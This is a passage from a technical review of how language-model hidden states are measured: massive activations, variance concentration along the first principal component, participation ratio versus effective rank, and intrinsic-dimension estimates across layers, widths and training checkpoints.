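To prove this, let v be any unit vector. The sum of (xᵢ · v)² over all tokens is the squared length that lies along v, and σ₁² is the largest value this sum can take. If v points along x₀, the first token contributes M and each of the others contributes |xᵢ|²cos²θᵢ, for a total of M + αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR. The total squared length is M + R, so the top direction's share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). Setting α to zero gives the earlier bound, M/(M + R).

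Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the first hidden state has length 100 and the other 999 have length 1. Then the squared length of the first hidden state, M, is 10,000, and the squared lengths of the others add up to R, which is 999. One direction therefore holds at least 10,000/10,999 of the total squared length, or about 91 percent, even if the other 999 hidden states are all perpendicular to each other. The effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is then at most about 2.5. If we drop the first token, the effective rank can be as high as 999.

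Mean cosine similarity would not detect this problem, because it scales every hidden state to the same length and only one pair in 500 includes the first token. If the 1,000 hidden states are all perpendicular to one another, their mean similarity is zero, even though one direction holds 91 percent of the squared length. High mean similarity requires an offset that most tokens share, but one very long hidden state is enough to dominate the variance, so a model can have either property or both.

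In the middle layers of Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B, the measured values almost match the bound, so the length of the first hidden state accounts for nearly all of the concentration there. To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the update that the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B writes to the first token. The first hidden state then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of at least a hundred times as long. The normalised entropy of the spectrum stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to its usual 0.02. The share of heads using the first token as a sink fell from at least 85 percent to zero.

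Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages. Removing one stage only partly restored the entropy, and removing all of them restored it fully. In some models the sinks remained even though the spectrum had broadened, so the removal affects variance more reliably than attention. This is because, by the theorem, the concentration follows from the lengths alone, while heads have to learn to use a sink.

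Massive activations form early in training. In Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the long first hidden state, the low entropy and the attention sinks all emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and persisted to the end. The earliest measurements were taken at steps 1, 1,000 and 2,000, so the onset isn't known more precisely.

### The share of variance along PC1

Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance in the first principal component (PC1) in models from several families, using Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens and subtracting the mean. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 5 percent of the variance at the embedding, 21 percent after layer 1, 59 percent after layer 2 and 93 percent after layer 3. Its share stayed above 87 percent until layer 8 and was 64 percent after the last layer. The final normalisation before the unembedding then reduced it to 6 percent,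 because it gives every token's vector a similar length.

In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along the first principal component (PC1) had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the length of its hidden state. PC1 also had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean hidden state. The two directions nearly align because a few very long vectors shift the mean towards themselves and also create most of the variation around it.

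A large PC1 share sets a strict limit on the participation ratio. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the sum of the squared shares is at least w², and therefore

PR = 1 / Σpᵢ² ≤ 1/w².

When w is 93 percent, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1.16, whatever the model's width. The next table shows how this limit changes when Delisle and Tan leave out the first position, which accounts for only about 1 percent of the tokens. All figures are for the middle layer. The start marker is a special token that some models expect before every text.

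| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Highest possible PR | PC1 share, first position dropped | Highest possible PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 1.07 | 3.9% | 661 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 1.17 | 88.2% | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 1.07 | 2.9% | 1,231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 1.04 | 91.3% | 1.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 1.71 | 66.7% | 2.25 |
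| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 129 | 8.7% | 132 |

Dropping the first position lowers the share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Llama runs without its usual start marker, it still has a dominant direction after the first position is dropped, which suggests that massive activations then also appear at later tokens. Gemma-2-2B has hardly any dominant direction without the marker. With the marker, dropping all special tokens lowers Gemma's share to 15 percent.

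Filtering by length does not require knowing where the extreme tokens are. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed hidden states more than five times the median length. This excluded 0.8 percent of tokens and lowered the PC1 share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 percent.

Text length also matters because longer texts usually dilute the extreme tokens. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88 percent of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 67 percent in passages of 512 and 33 percent in passages of 2,049. The highest possible participation ratio therefore rises from 1.3 to 9.2, even though the model is the same.

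### What a participation ratio near 1 says about the other directions

It says almost nothing. If the variance outside PC1 has a participation ratio of its own, PR′, the overall figure is

1/PR = w² + (1 − w)² / PR′.

Suppose a model has a width of 768 and w = 0.93. If all the remaining variance lies along one other direction, PR′ is 1 and the participation ratio is 1.150. If it spreads evenly over the other 767 directions, PR′ is 767 and the participation ratio is 1.156. These values differ by less than 1 percent, although ordinary hidden states occupy hundreds of times as many dimensions in the second case.

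The low figure still correctly describes the stored vectors. It shows that a few hidden states are far longer than the rest, or that one coordinate varies far more than the others, which matters when compressing hidden states or training a sparse autoencoder on them. It cannot show that the model has spare width, because the extreme tokens are rare and the model can use the remaining directions freely at all the other tokens.

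Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest that the directions outside the first principal component (PC1) carry most of the information about the text. They trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from hidden states averaged over up to 64 tokens. Classifiers using the full hidden state had an average accuracy of 79 to 86 percent, depending on the model. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers using PC1 alone reached 38 to 40 percent, little better than guessing. In Pythia-1.4B, the directions outside PC1 also explained 93 percent of the variation in how common the current token was, compared with 0.2 percent for PC1.

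The remaining variance is spread across more than a few dimensions. In every model where Delisle and Tan made the comparison, keeping 64 principal components left more than 12 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. This result sets only a lower limit on how many directions that variance covers. A separate measurement, with the extreme tokens removed or every hidden state scaled to the same length, is needed to tell whether it covers a hundred or several thousand.

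## Spectra across layers, model families and widths

The residual stream looks much broader when the hidden states with the largest norms are excluded. Wang and colleagues analyzed 10 million Llama-3.1-8B vectors without extreme norms and found an effective rank, computed from singular values, of 3,664 at layer 7, 3,611 at layer 15 and 3,634 at layer 23. These values are 88 to 89 percent of the width and hardly change with depth.

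The attention and feed-forward outputs added to the stream have different spectra. Feed-forward outputs also had effective ranks near 90 percent of the width in most layers, but lower ranks in the last two. Attention outputs had effective ranks of only 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654 at the same three layers, or 57 to 65 percent of the width. Wang and colleagues investigated the rank of attention outputs because sparse autoencoders trained on them had many dictionary entries that never became active.

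At layer 15, every singular value of the residual stream was more than 1 percent of the largest one, so no direction was empty. The variance could still differ greatly between directions, because a singular value that is 1 percent of the largest corresponds to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance.

The 90 percent figure also has exceptions. The table gives effective ranks for the middle layer of several models, with the share of the width in brackets.

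| Model and text | Width | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, general text | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, general text | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, general text | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, general text | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
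| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

In two of the Qwen3 measurements, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output. Wang and colleagues note that residual streams can be low-rank on narrow datasets. This fits the result for code but not the Qwen3-4B result, which they measured on general text.

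Leftover outliers may also contribute to Qwen3-4B's low effective rank. The longest vectors inflate the standard deviation, so a cut-off of five standard deviations can miss vectors that are still many times longer than average. If one direction in a stream of width 2,560 held 99 percent of the variance and the others had a spectrum like Llama's, the effective rank would be about 990, the same as Qwen3-4B's. Delisle and Tan found an equally dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B. But Qwen3-4B's attention and feed-forward outputs were also unusually low-dimensional, so outliers in the stream may not fully explain the result.

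### Why attention outputs are narrower

An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one vector z and multiplies it by an output matrix W. The variance of the resulting update along a direction e is

Var(z along We) × |We|².

The variance can therefore be small either because the heads' outputs vary little along We or because the matrix shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues calculated both factors. They found that the spectrum of the update followed the heads' outputs along the leading directions, while the drop among the weakest directions came mainly from the matrix.

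They suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, for a total of exactly 4,096, so any overlap leaves part of the stream uncovered. This argument is incomplete, because 32 random subspaces of that size would almost certainly still cover all 4,096 dimensions, though unevenly. If the heads' outputs varied equally in every direction and the matrix were random, the effective rank would be about 80 percent of the width. Chance overlap could explain about half of the shortfall at layer 15, and the rest must come from what the model learned.

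The residual stream can have a high effective dimensionality even when each attention block's output has a low one, because the stream also contains the embeddings and the feed-forward updates, and attention blocks in different layers can write to different subspaces.

### Participation ratios for a few hundred prompts

Guda studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found far lower dimensions. The sample contains one hidden state per prompt, taken at the final token, and the method splits each one into four perpendicular parts:

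1. The part along the unembedding vector of the token that the model is about to predict.
2. The part in the leading subspace, which contains the directions along which the remaining hidden states differ most between prompts. The number of directions equals the participation ratio of those hidden states, rounded to a whole number.
3. The part in a second subspace, found in the same way from what is left.
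4. The remainder, which spans thousands of dimensions.

On prompts with one-word answers, the participation ratio in the eight base models was 2.9 to 7.2 in the leading subspace and 38 to 64 in the remainder. The ranges were similar in the ten instruction-tuned models, at 2.3 to 5.0 and 33 to 65.

Guda calls the first three parts the prediction interface and concludes that models read out the next token through a narrow band of fixed size. The dimension counts do not establish this, although Guda's intervention experiments provide separate evidence for it. The leading subspace is perpendicular to the predicted token's direction by construction and otherwise depends only on variance. In the instruction-tuned models, the predicted token's direction was on average 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance. Removing that direction therefore hardly changes the axes, so an ordinary principal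 component analysis would find nearly the same leading subspace. Guda acknowledges that the study did not test whether replacing the predicted token's direction with another would give the same result.

The low dimension of the leading subspace also follows partly from the method. Its participation ratio cannot exceed the number of directions it contains, and that number is set by rounding the participation ratio of all the hidden states after step 1. The underlying finding is that these hidden states together have a participation ratio of about 4 on this set of prompts.

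The set has 224 prompts, made from 14 questions with 16 wordings each. The wordings cover every combination of four optional changes: a paraphrase, a different way of restricting the answer, an irrelevant preamble and a different format instruction. If the question and each change shifted the hidden state independently, all the differences between prompts would lie within 17 directions, 13 for the questions and 4 for the changes. In the instruction-tuned models, the participation ratios of the two subspaces add up to about 14.5. The similarity to 17 may be a coincidence, since paraphrasing hardly moved the hidden states within the leading subspace.

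A different set of prompts, 96 story openings, gives clearer evidence. The participation ratio of the leading subspace averaged 13.6 on these prompts, compared with 4.0 on the other set. There were fewer story prompts, so sample size cannot explain the increase. The participation ratio of all the hidden states together on the story openings was about 22 at the one layer for which Guda reports it.

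### Why 3,611 and 4 can both be right

The choice of formula accounts for a large part of the gap. Suppose the k-th largest variance in a stream of width 4,096 is proportional to 1/k^0.76. The effective rank computed from singular values is then about 3,610, which matches the value for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15. The effective rank computed from variances is about 1,600, and the participation ratio is about 290. This spectrum is an assumption, but its first principal component would hold 3.7 percent of the variance, close to the 2.9 percent that Delisle and Tan measured in the same model with the first position excluded.

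A small sample lowers the count further. By the rule of Chun and colleagues given earlier, 224 independent samples from this spectrum would have a participation ratio of about 126, but the measured value is about 4, which is 30 times lower. For 96 samples the rule predicts 72, and the story openings gave about 22, which is about 3 times lower. Because the gap is much smaller for these more varied prompts, the narrow range of prompts in the 224-sample set is probably the main cause of its 30-fold gap.

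| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Guda | Does it matter here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Effective rank on singular values | Participation ratio | Yes, by calculation |
| Sample size | 10 million vectors | 84 to 224 prompts | Yes, since no count can exceed 223 |
| Range of text | Large text collections | 14 questions, or sets of short openings | Yes, both studies found different values for different texts |
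| Token position | Throughout the text | Final token only | Probably, but neither study tested it |
| Very long vectors | Removed | Kept | Probably not much |

Token position probably matters because Guda's example questions all end with "Final answer:", so the identity of the last token adds no variation.

Outliers are unlikely to explain this gap, although they can completely change other measurements. Massive activations usually occur at the first token, which Guda did not sample. In seven of the models, the standard deviation of the hidden states' lengths was only 2 to 4 percent of their mean.

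Sample size hardly affects the leading subspace but affects the remainder more. The same rule raises the range from 33–65 to 39–92. This correction is probably too small because it treats 16 wordings of one question as independent samples.

### Whether the dimension grows with width

The two studies' results also differ on width. Guda found no sign that wider models use more dimensions on the same prompts. The table shows participation ratios for pairs of instruction-tuned models from the same family.

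| Model | Width | Leading subspace, questions | Remainder, questions | Leading subspace, story openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 33.0 | 5.9 |

Across all ten instruction-tuned models, the correlation between width and the participation ratio of the leading subspace was 0.27 on the questions and −0.29 on the story openings. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, since a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. Among the base models, this ratio rose from 2.9 to 5.0 in the Llama family as the width doubled, but fell slightly with width in the Qwen family.

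Guda concludes that extra width adds capacity without adding effective dimensions. The limited set of prompts is a simpler explanation. If 14 questions in 16 wordings require only a few directions, a model twice as wide would not need more.

On varied text, effective rank did grow with width. Pythia-2.8B is 3.3 times as wide as Pythia-160M, and Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank 3.5 times as high. With this measure, however, the growth could come mostly from directions with little variance. A participation ratio computed from millions of varied tokens, at several widths in one family, would help separate these explanations.

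### Inside the feed-forward block

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, applied both kinds of measure inside the feed-forward block, rather than to the residual stream, while varying the block's width. A feed-forward block expands its input of d numbers to D numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to d numbers before adding it to the residual stream. They measured the D numbers after the nonlinear function. They trained Llama-style models of three sizes and varied D from d to 8d while keeping the residual stream's width, d, fixed at 512 or 768.

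| Model size | D | Participation ratio | Effective rank on variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 11 | 112 |
| 70 million | 4,096 | 46 | 975 |
| 130 million | 768 | 14 | 135 |
| 130 million | 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 |
| 250 million | 768 | 20 | 221 |
| 250 million | 6,144 | 80 | 1,777 |

When D increased eightfold, the effective rank rose eight- to ninefold, but the participation ratio only about quadrupled. Power-law fits across all eight widths gave exponents on D between 0.87 and 1.07 for the effective rank and between 0.41 and 0.60 for the participation ratio. Jha and Reagen call this tail-first growth, because a wider block mainly gains directions with little variance.

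The slower growth of the participation ratio is less certain than the fitted powers suggest. In the smallest model, the ratio stayed between 10 and 21 up to D = 6d, then jumped to 48 at 7d. The confidence intervals for the smallest and largest models include both no growth and growth in proportion to D.

Jha and Reagen also found that the position of the normalisation step affects the spectrum. When they placed it after each block in the 250-million-parameter model, widening D from d to 2.67d collapsed nearly all the variance into one or two directions, and perplexity rose from 27 to 1,428. Normalising the block's weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 25. The low participation ratio in this case indicated failed training rather than spare capacity in a well-trained model.

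These results cannot be carried over to the residual stream. A block's output has only d numbers however large D is, so extra directions inside the block need not add directions to the stream.

### The state needed to predict later text

A different kind of spectrum can be computed from the model's outputs alone. The softmax bottleneck limits the logits for the next token, but a model must also retain what it needs to predict later tokens. Golowich and colleagues study this with a matrix of logits. Each row corresponds to a history, which is text the model has already read. Each column pairs a future, which is text that could follow the history, with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is that token's logit after the model reads the history and then the future.

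This matrix can have a high rank despite the softmax bottleneck. Even in a model of width 1, where the logits after any text are a multiple of one fixed vector, each pair of history and future can have its own multiple. A table of these multiples can therefore have any rank up to the number of histories or the number of futures, whichever is smaller.

Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. This gives a matrix of roughly 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. The singular values fell as about 1/rank^0.536 for the open model OLMo-7b and as 1/rank^0.374 for an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

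When singular values decay as a power law with an exponent above 0.5, their squares have a finite sum even in an infinitely large matrix, so a fixed number of directions can capture any chosen share of the total. Below 0.5, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Golowich and colleagues conclude that trained models have exponents above 0.5.

However, OLMo-7b is only just above the threshold. If its power law continued indefinitely, capturing 90 percent of the total would take about 40 trillion directions. In a matrix with 10,000 rows that followed the law exactly, it would take about 2,600. The fitted exponent also tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, so extrapolating to all possible texts is risky.

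Other tests give stronger support for shared structure. Golowich and colleagues replaced the matrix with approximations of rank 5 to 500 and compared the resulting token probabilities with the model's. The error fell steadily with rank, at a similar rate for matrices of different sizes. When they shuffled the tokens of the futures into nonsense, many of the linear relationships between histories stayed the same. Similar relationships also appeared in different trained models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. This suggests the structure comes largely from the text and not from one architecture.

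If the matrix has rank r, r numbers are enough to summarise any history. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, a 2025 follow-up paper, points out that there must be r basis histories whose rows combine to give every other row. The r weights in that combination then determine the logits after every possible future. Golowich and colleagues prove that such a model can also run as a simple recurrent system whose state is a vector of r numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. The proof requires an exact rank, but trained models are only approximately low-rank.

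The rank r is not a count of residual stream dimensions. Later tokens can attend to information from every earlier position at every layer, so a transformer's memory of a history does not have to fit in one hidden state and can exceed the width of the stream. The transformer could also need fewer than r numbers because, unlike the recurrent system, it can update its memory nonlinearly.

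## Local and nonlinear dimension of hidden states

Hidden states on a curved surface can have a much lower intrinsic dimension than linear dimension. The circle described earlier is a mild case, with one against two. A more extreme case is the set of points

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t),

where t takes random values between 0 and 2π. One number, t, determines every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But all 4,096 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio and both effective ranks are 4,096. Both answers are right. The first is the number of quantities that vary, and the second is the number of directions they vary over, which matters to anything that reads the points linearly. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a neuroscience review,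 calls the two quantities intrinsic and embedding dimensionality.

Detecting the curve takes many points. In a sample of 100, almost every pair is about 64 apart, so each point's two nearest neighbours are at nearly the same distance, and TwoNN (the two-nearest-neighbour estimator) returns a value far above the curve's dimension of 1.

### Intrinsic dimension and width

Lee and colleagues measured both kinds of dimension in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the last token of 17-word sequences, in sets of 10,000, drawn from their template grammar and from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. TwoNN gave values on the order of ten at every width, while the number of components covering 99 percent of the variance grew in proportion to width. Across the Pythia models, this number rose by 0.46 per added dimension of width on the grammar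 with all slots free and by 0.81 on the Pile.

The TwoNN estimate rises with model width, but much more slowly than the width itself. On the Pile, it rose by 0.0017 per added dimension of width, or almost 9 between the narrowest model (width 128) and the widest (5,120). This is a substantial increase for an estimate on the order of ten.

Sample size affects both results. With more data, the 99 percent count would rise, especially in wide models, so it would probably increase faster with width.

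TwoNN's tendency to underestimate high dimensions, described earlier, matters more. If hidden states formed a Gaussian cloud with no curvature, and their variances followed the 1/k^0.76 spectrum assumed earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, their intrinsic dimension would be 4,096. A rough calculation suggests that TwoNN would return 100 to 200 for 10,000 points. Low-variance directions hardly change the distances between points, so the estimate would rise slowly if a wider model added more of them. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, confirmed in simulations that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimate drastically more as the true dimension grows.

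Sample size alone probably does not lower the estimate to ten, but it could account for much of the gap. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak TwoNN values of 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and describes this as using 1 to 3 percent of the width. This percentage does not measure the share of directions in use.

Lee and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence, which lowered the TwoNN estimate and raised the 99 percent count. They conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects surface variety. Increasing the number of free choices in a sentence from 3 to 12 raised the TwoNN estimate by about 25 in trained models, so the estimate does not count those choices directly.

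### The peak in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of five models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They applied GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, to the hidden states of the last token in 20-word sequences. For each layer, they chose a range of distances over which the estimate was stable.

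The estimates were again on the order of ten. In four models they began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B the peak lasted from layer 17 to 23. Shuffled text produced no peak. Small classifiers trained to detect scrambled word order or an out-of-place word were generally most accurate within the peak, while classifiers for sentence length became less accurate there. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage at which a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input.

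Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better, with a correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the average prediction error. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three text collections.

Later work has reproduced the peak. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found a similar peak in many open-weight models, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found one with 100-word sequences. The 2026 paper also reports a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

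*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that dimension is highest in the middle layers. In models that generate text, the top direction's share of the variance peaked in the middle layers, which implies a low participation ratio there. Massive activations probably explain the conflict, because they dominate the variance but hardly affect the distances between ordinary tokens, which the nonlinear estimate relies on. Cheng and colleagues also sampled only last tokens, where massive activations are rare.

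### How repeated words change the estimate

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) showed in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the estimate also depends on how often the final word repeats. They built sets of 10,000 passages, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Hidden states for the same word tend to cluster. If each noun has m passages and the estimator uses the k nearest neighbours, the neighbours usually all share the same final word when k is below m, so the estimate describes how one word's hidden states vary with context. For larger k, it increasingly describes how the hidden states of different words are arranged.

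With N passages, the switch begins at N/k different nouns. For k = 16 and 10,000 passages, that is 625 nouns. Osman and colleagues found the switch at the predicted point in all eight models they tested.

Comparisons of intrinsic dimension between types of text can therefore be misleading. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in a plain sample, but a lower one when both groups had 25 different words with 400 passages each. In a sample of ordinary text, a common word such as "the" may end hundreds of passages, while most words end only one or two.

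The middle-layer peak appeared on both sides of the switch, so word repetition does not explain it. At the switch, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, where the clusters of same-word states loosen. Osman and colleagues consider that peak an artefact. The late peaks in ordinary text could have the same cause, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether the estimates measure a dimension at all

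Schulte and Rügamer raise the more basic objection that estimates of intrinsic dimension do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. Neural network layers are generally Lipschitz maps, which stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot spread a line out to fill a plane, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates do rise in early layers.

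For language models, this argument applies to the hidden states of all tokens in a text taken together, but the measurements use only the last token's hidden state, which gains information from the other tokens through attention. For example, if every text has the same length and ends in the same token, the last token's hidden state starts as the same vector in every text, so the set of these states has dimension 0. After one attention block the states can differ, so their dimension can rise.

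Their other argument, which is harder to avoid, is that the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Lee and colleagues accept that their points are discrete, and treat the estimate as the dimension the points would have if they came from a continuous surface.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates instead reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the entropy of the spectrum at the last token rose and fell across the layers much as the GRIDE estimate did. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a cloud with no curvature gets a low estimate because its spectrum is uneven. However, shuffling words moved TwoNN and the 99 percent count in opposite directions, so the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable.

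### Dimension within a text and across texts

Hidden states can occupy few directions within each text and still spread over most of the stream's dimensions when we pool many texts. Suppose the hidden states of each text spread evenly over 20 directions, chosen at random for that text from 4,096, so that each text has a participation ratio of 20. If we treat each text's directions as separate features, the superposition formula given earlier predicts a participation ratio of about 1,340 for 100 pooled texts and 3,400 for 1,000.

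*Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) found that the tokens within a sequence lie on surfaces of much lower dimension than the model's width. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the dimension tends to be higher for prompts whose tokens are harder for the model to predict.

In the forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) looked for the directions that Llama-3-8B needs for a single text. tailcalled stacked the vectors from every layer and token into one matrix, ranked its directions by singular value, and restricted every block's update to the top n directions to find the n at which the model predicts the text as well as before. For a short passage on the meaning of life, n was 1,886.

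The figure of 1,886 partly reflects the length of the passage. About 70 tokens and 32 layers give a matrix of some 2,300 rows, which can span at most that many directions. The figure also combines the layers, so it is not the dimension of any single layer.

The overlaps between the subspaces for four different texts were within about 1 percent of the overlap expected between random subspaces, which is ab/4,096 for two subspaces with a and b dimensions. tailcalled then repeated the experiment on 1,291 texts generated by the model, mostly maths questions. Even the least-used direction was in the subspaces of about half of these texts, and tailcalled concludes that the model has no directions reserved for particular subjects.

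The larger experiment also shows that the subspaces are not random. In random subspaces, each direction would appear in nearly the same number of texts, within a few dozen. The counts ranged from about 625 to nearly 1,291, so some directions appear in almost every text. Comparing pairs of texts could easily miss this variation. If the average direction appears in 64 percent of texts, a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across directions would change the overlap between two texts by less than 2 percent.

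### Token embeddings do not form a smooth surface

Estimators of intrinsic dimension assume that points lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption for the embedding vectors that start the residual stream. On a manifold of dimension m, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token grows roughly as r^m, so a plot of the log of this number against log r is a straight line with slope m. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly with distance.

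| Model | Width | Tokens that fail the test | Median dimension, small distances | Median dimension, larger distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about 0.1 percent of the tokens failed the test, too few to change an average much. Passing does not prove that a neighbourhood is smooth. The variation in dimension matters more. At small distances in Mistral-7B, a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 9 or less and another quarter had 220 or more. A single figure for the whole vocabulary describes neither group, and it depends on the distances used. Meaning may account for some of the variation, since *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured a local linear dimension from each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours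 and found lower values where the neighbours were related in meaning.

These tests do not cover hidden states in later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings can persist into the output of almost any transformer. Two of the four models do not meet those conditions when the small-distance dimensions are used.

### Different prompts give different hidden states

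Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. A low intrinsic dimension therefore need not mean that a model has discarded most of its input.

For two different prompts s and s′, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their final hidden states when the model has weights θ. With the usual transformer components, D is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which D is not zero. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same final hidden state with probability zero, and they show that this remains true after training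 with gradient descent.

They also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two hidden states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Their algorithm exactly recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2's hidden states at one layer. It tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state, so it needs the state at every position, not just the last.

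The theorem holds at any width, so it does not show that a model needs many dimensions. For example, a single number identifies each point on the curve at the start. The theorem also does not show that later blocks can use the difference between two nearby states.

The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision. At 16 bits per entry, a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B holds 65,536 bits, and identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must produce the same hidden state.

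## How effective dimension changes during training

Most of the measurements so far are of finished models. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Measurements of these checkpoints show that effective dimension does not simply grow or shrink as a model improves.

Razzhigaev and colleagues used TwoNN to measure intrinsic dimension at checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, TinyLlama-1.1B and four Bloom models. The average across layers rose sharply early in training and then declined. The timing of these changes did not follow the learning-rate warmup, the initial period when training steps gradually get larger.

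In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the linear spectrum instead. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which the research institute AI2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens and kept the last layer's hidden state for the final token of each text. Like other last-token samples, this one captures variation between texts but not within them, and it mostly avoids massive activations.

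They calculated the effective rank on variances and a decay exponent, α, from each spectrum. They found α by fitting a power law in which the k-th largest variance is proportional to 1/k^α. A higher α means a steeper spectrum and fewer effective dimensions. If a stream of width 4,096 followed this law exactly, its effective rank would be about 3,140 at α = 0.5, 430 at α = 1 and 21 at α = 1.5.

### Three phases of pretraining

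The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. Li and colleagues found this sequence in both model families and at intermediate layers as well as the last. They also found it when they changed the number of texts, their length or the dataset.

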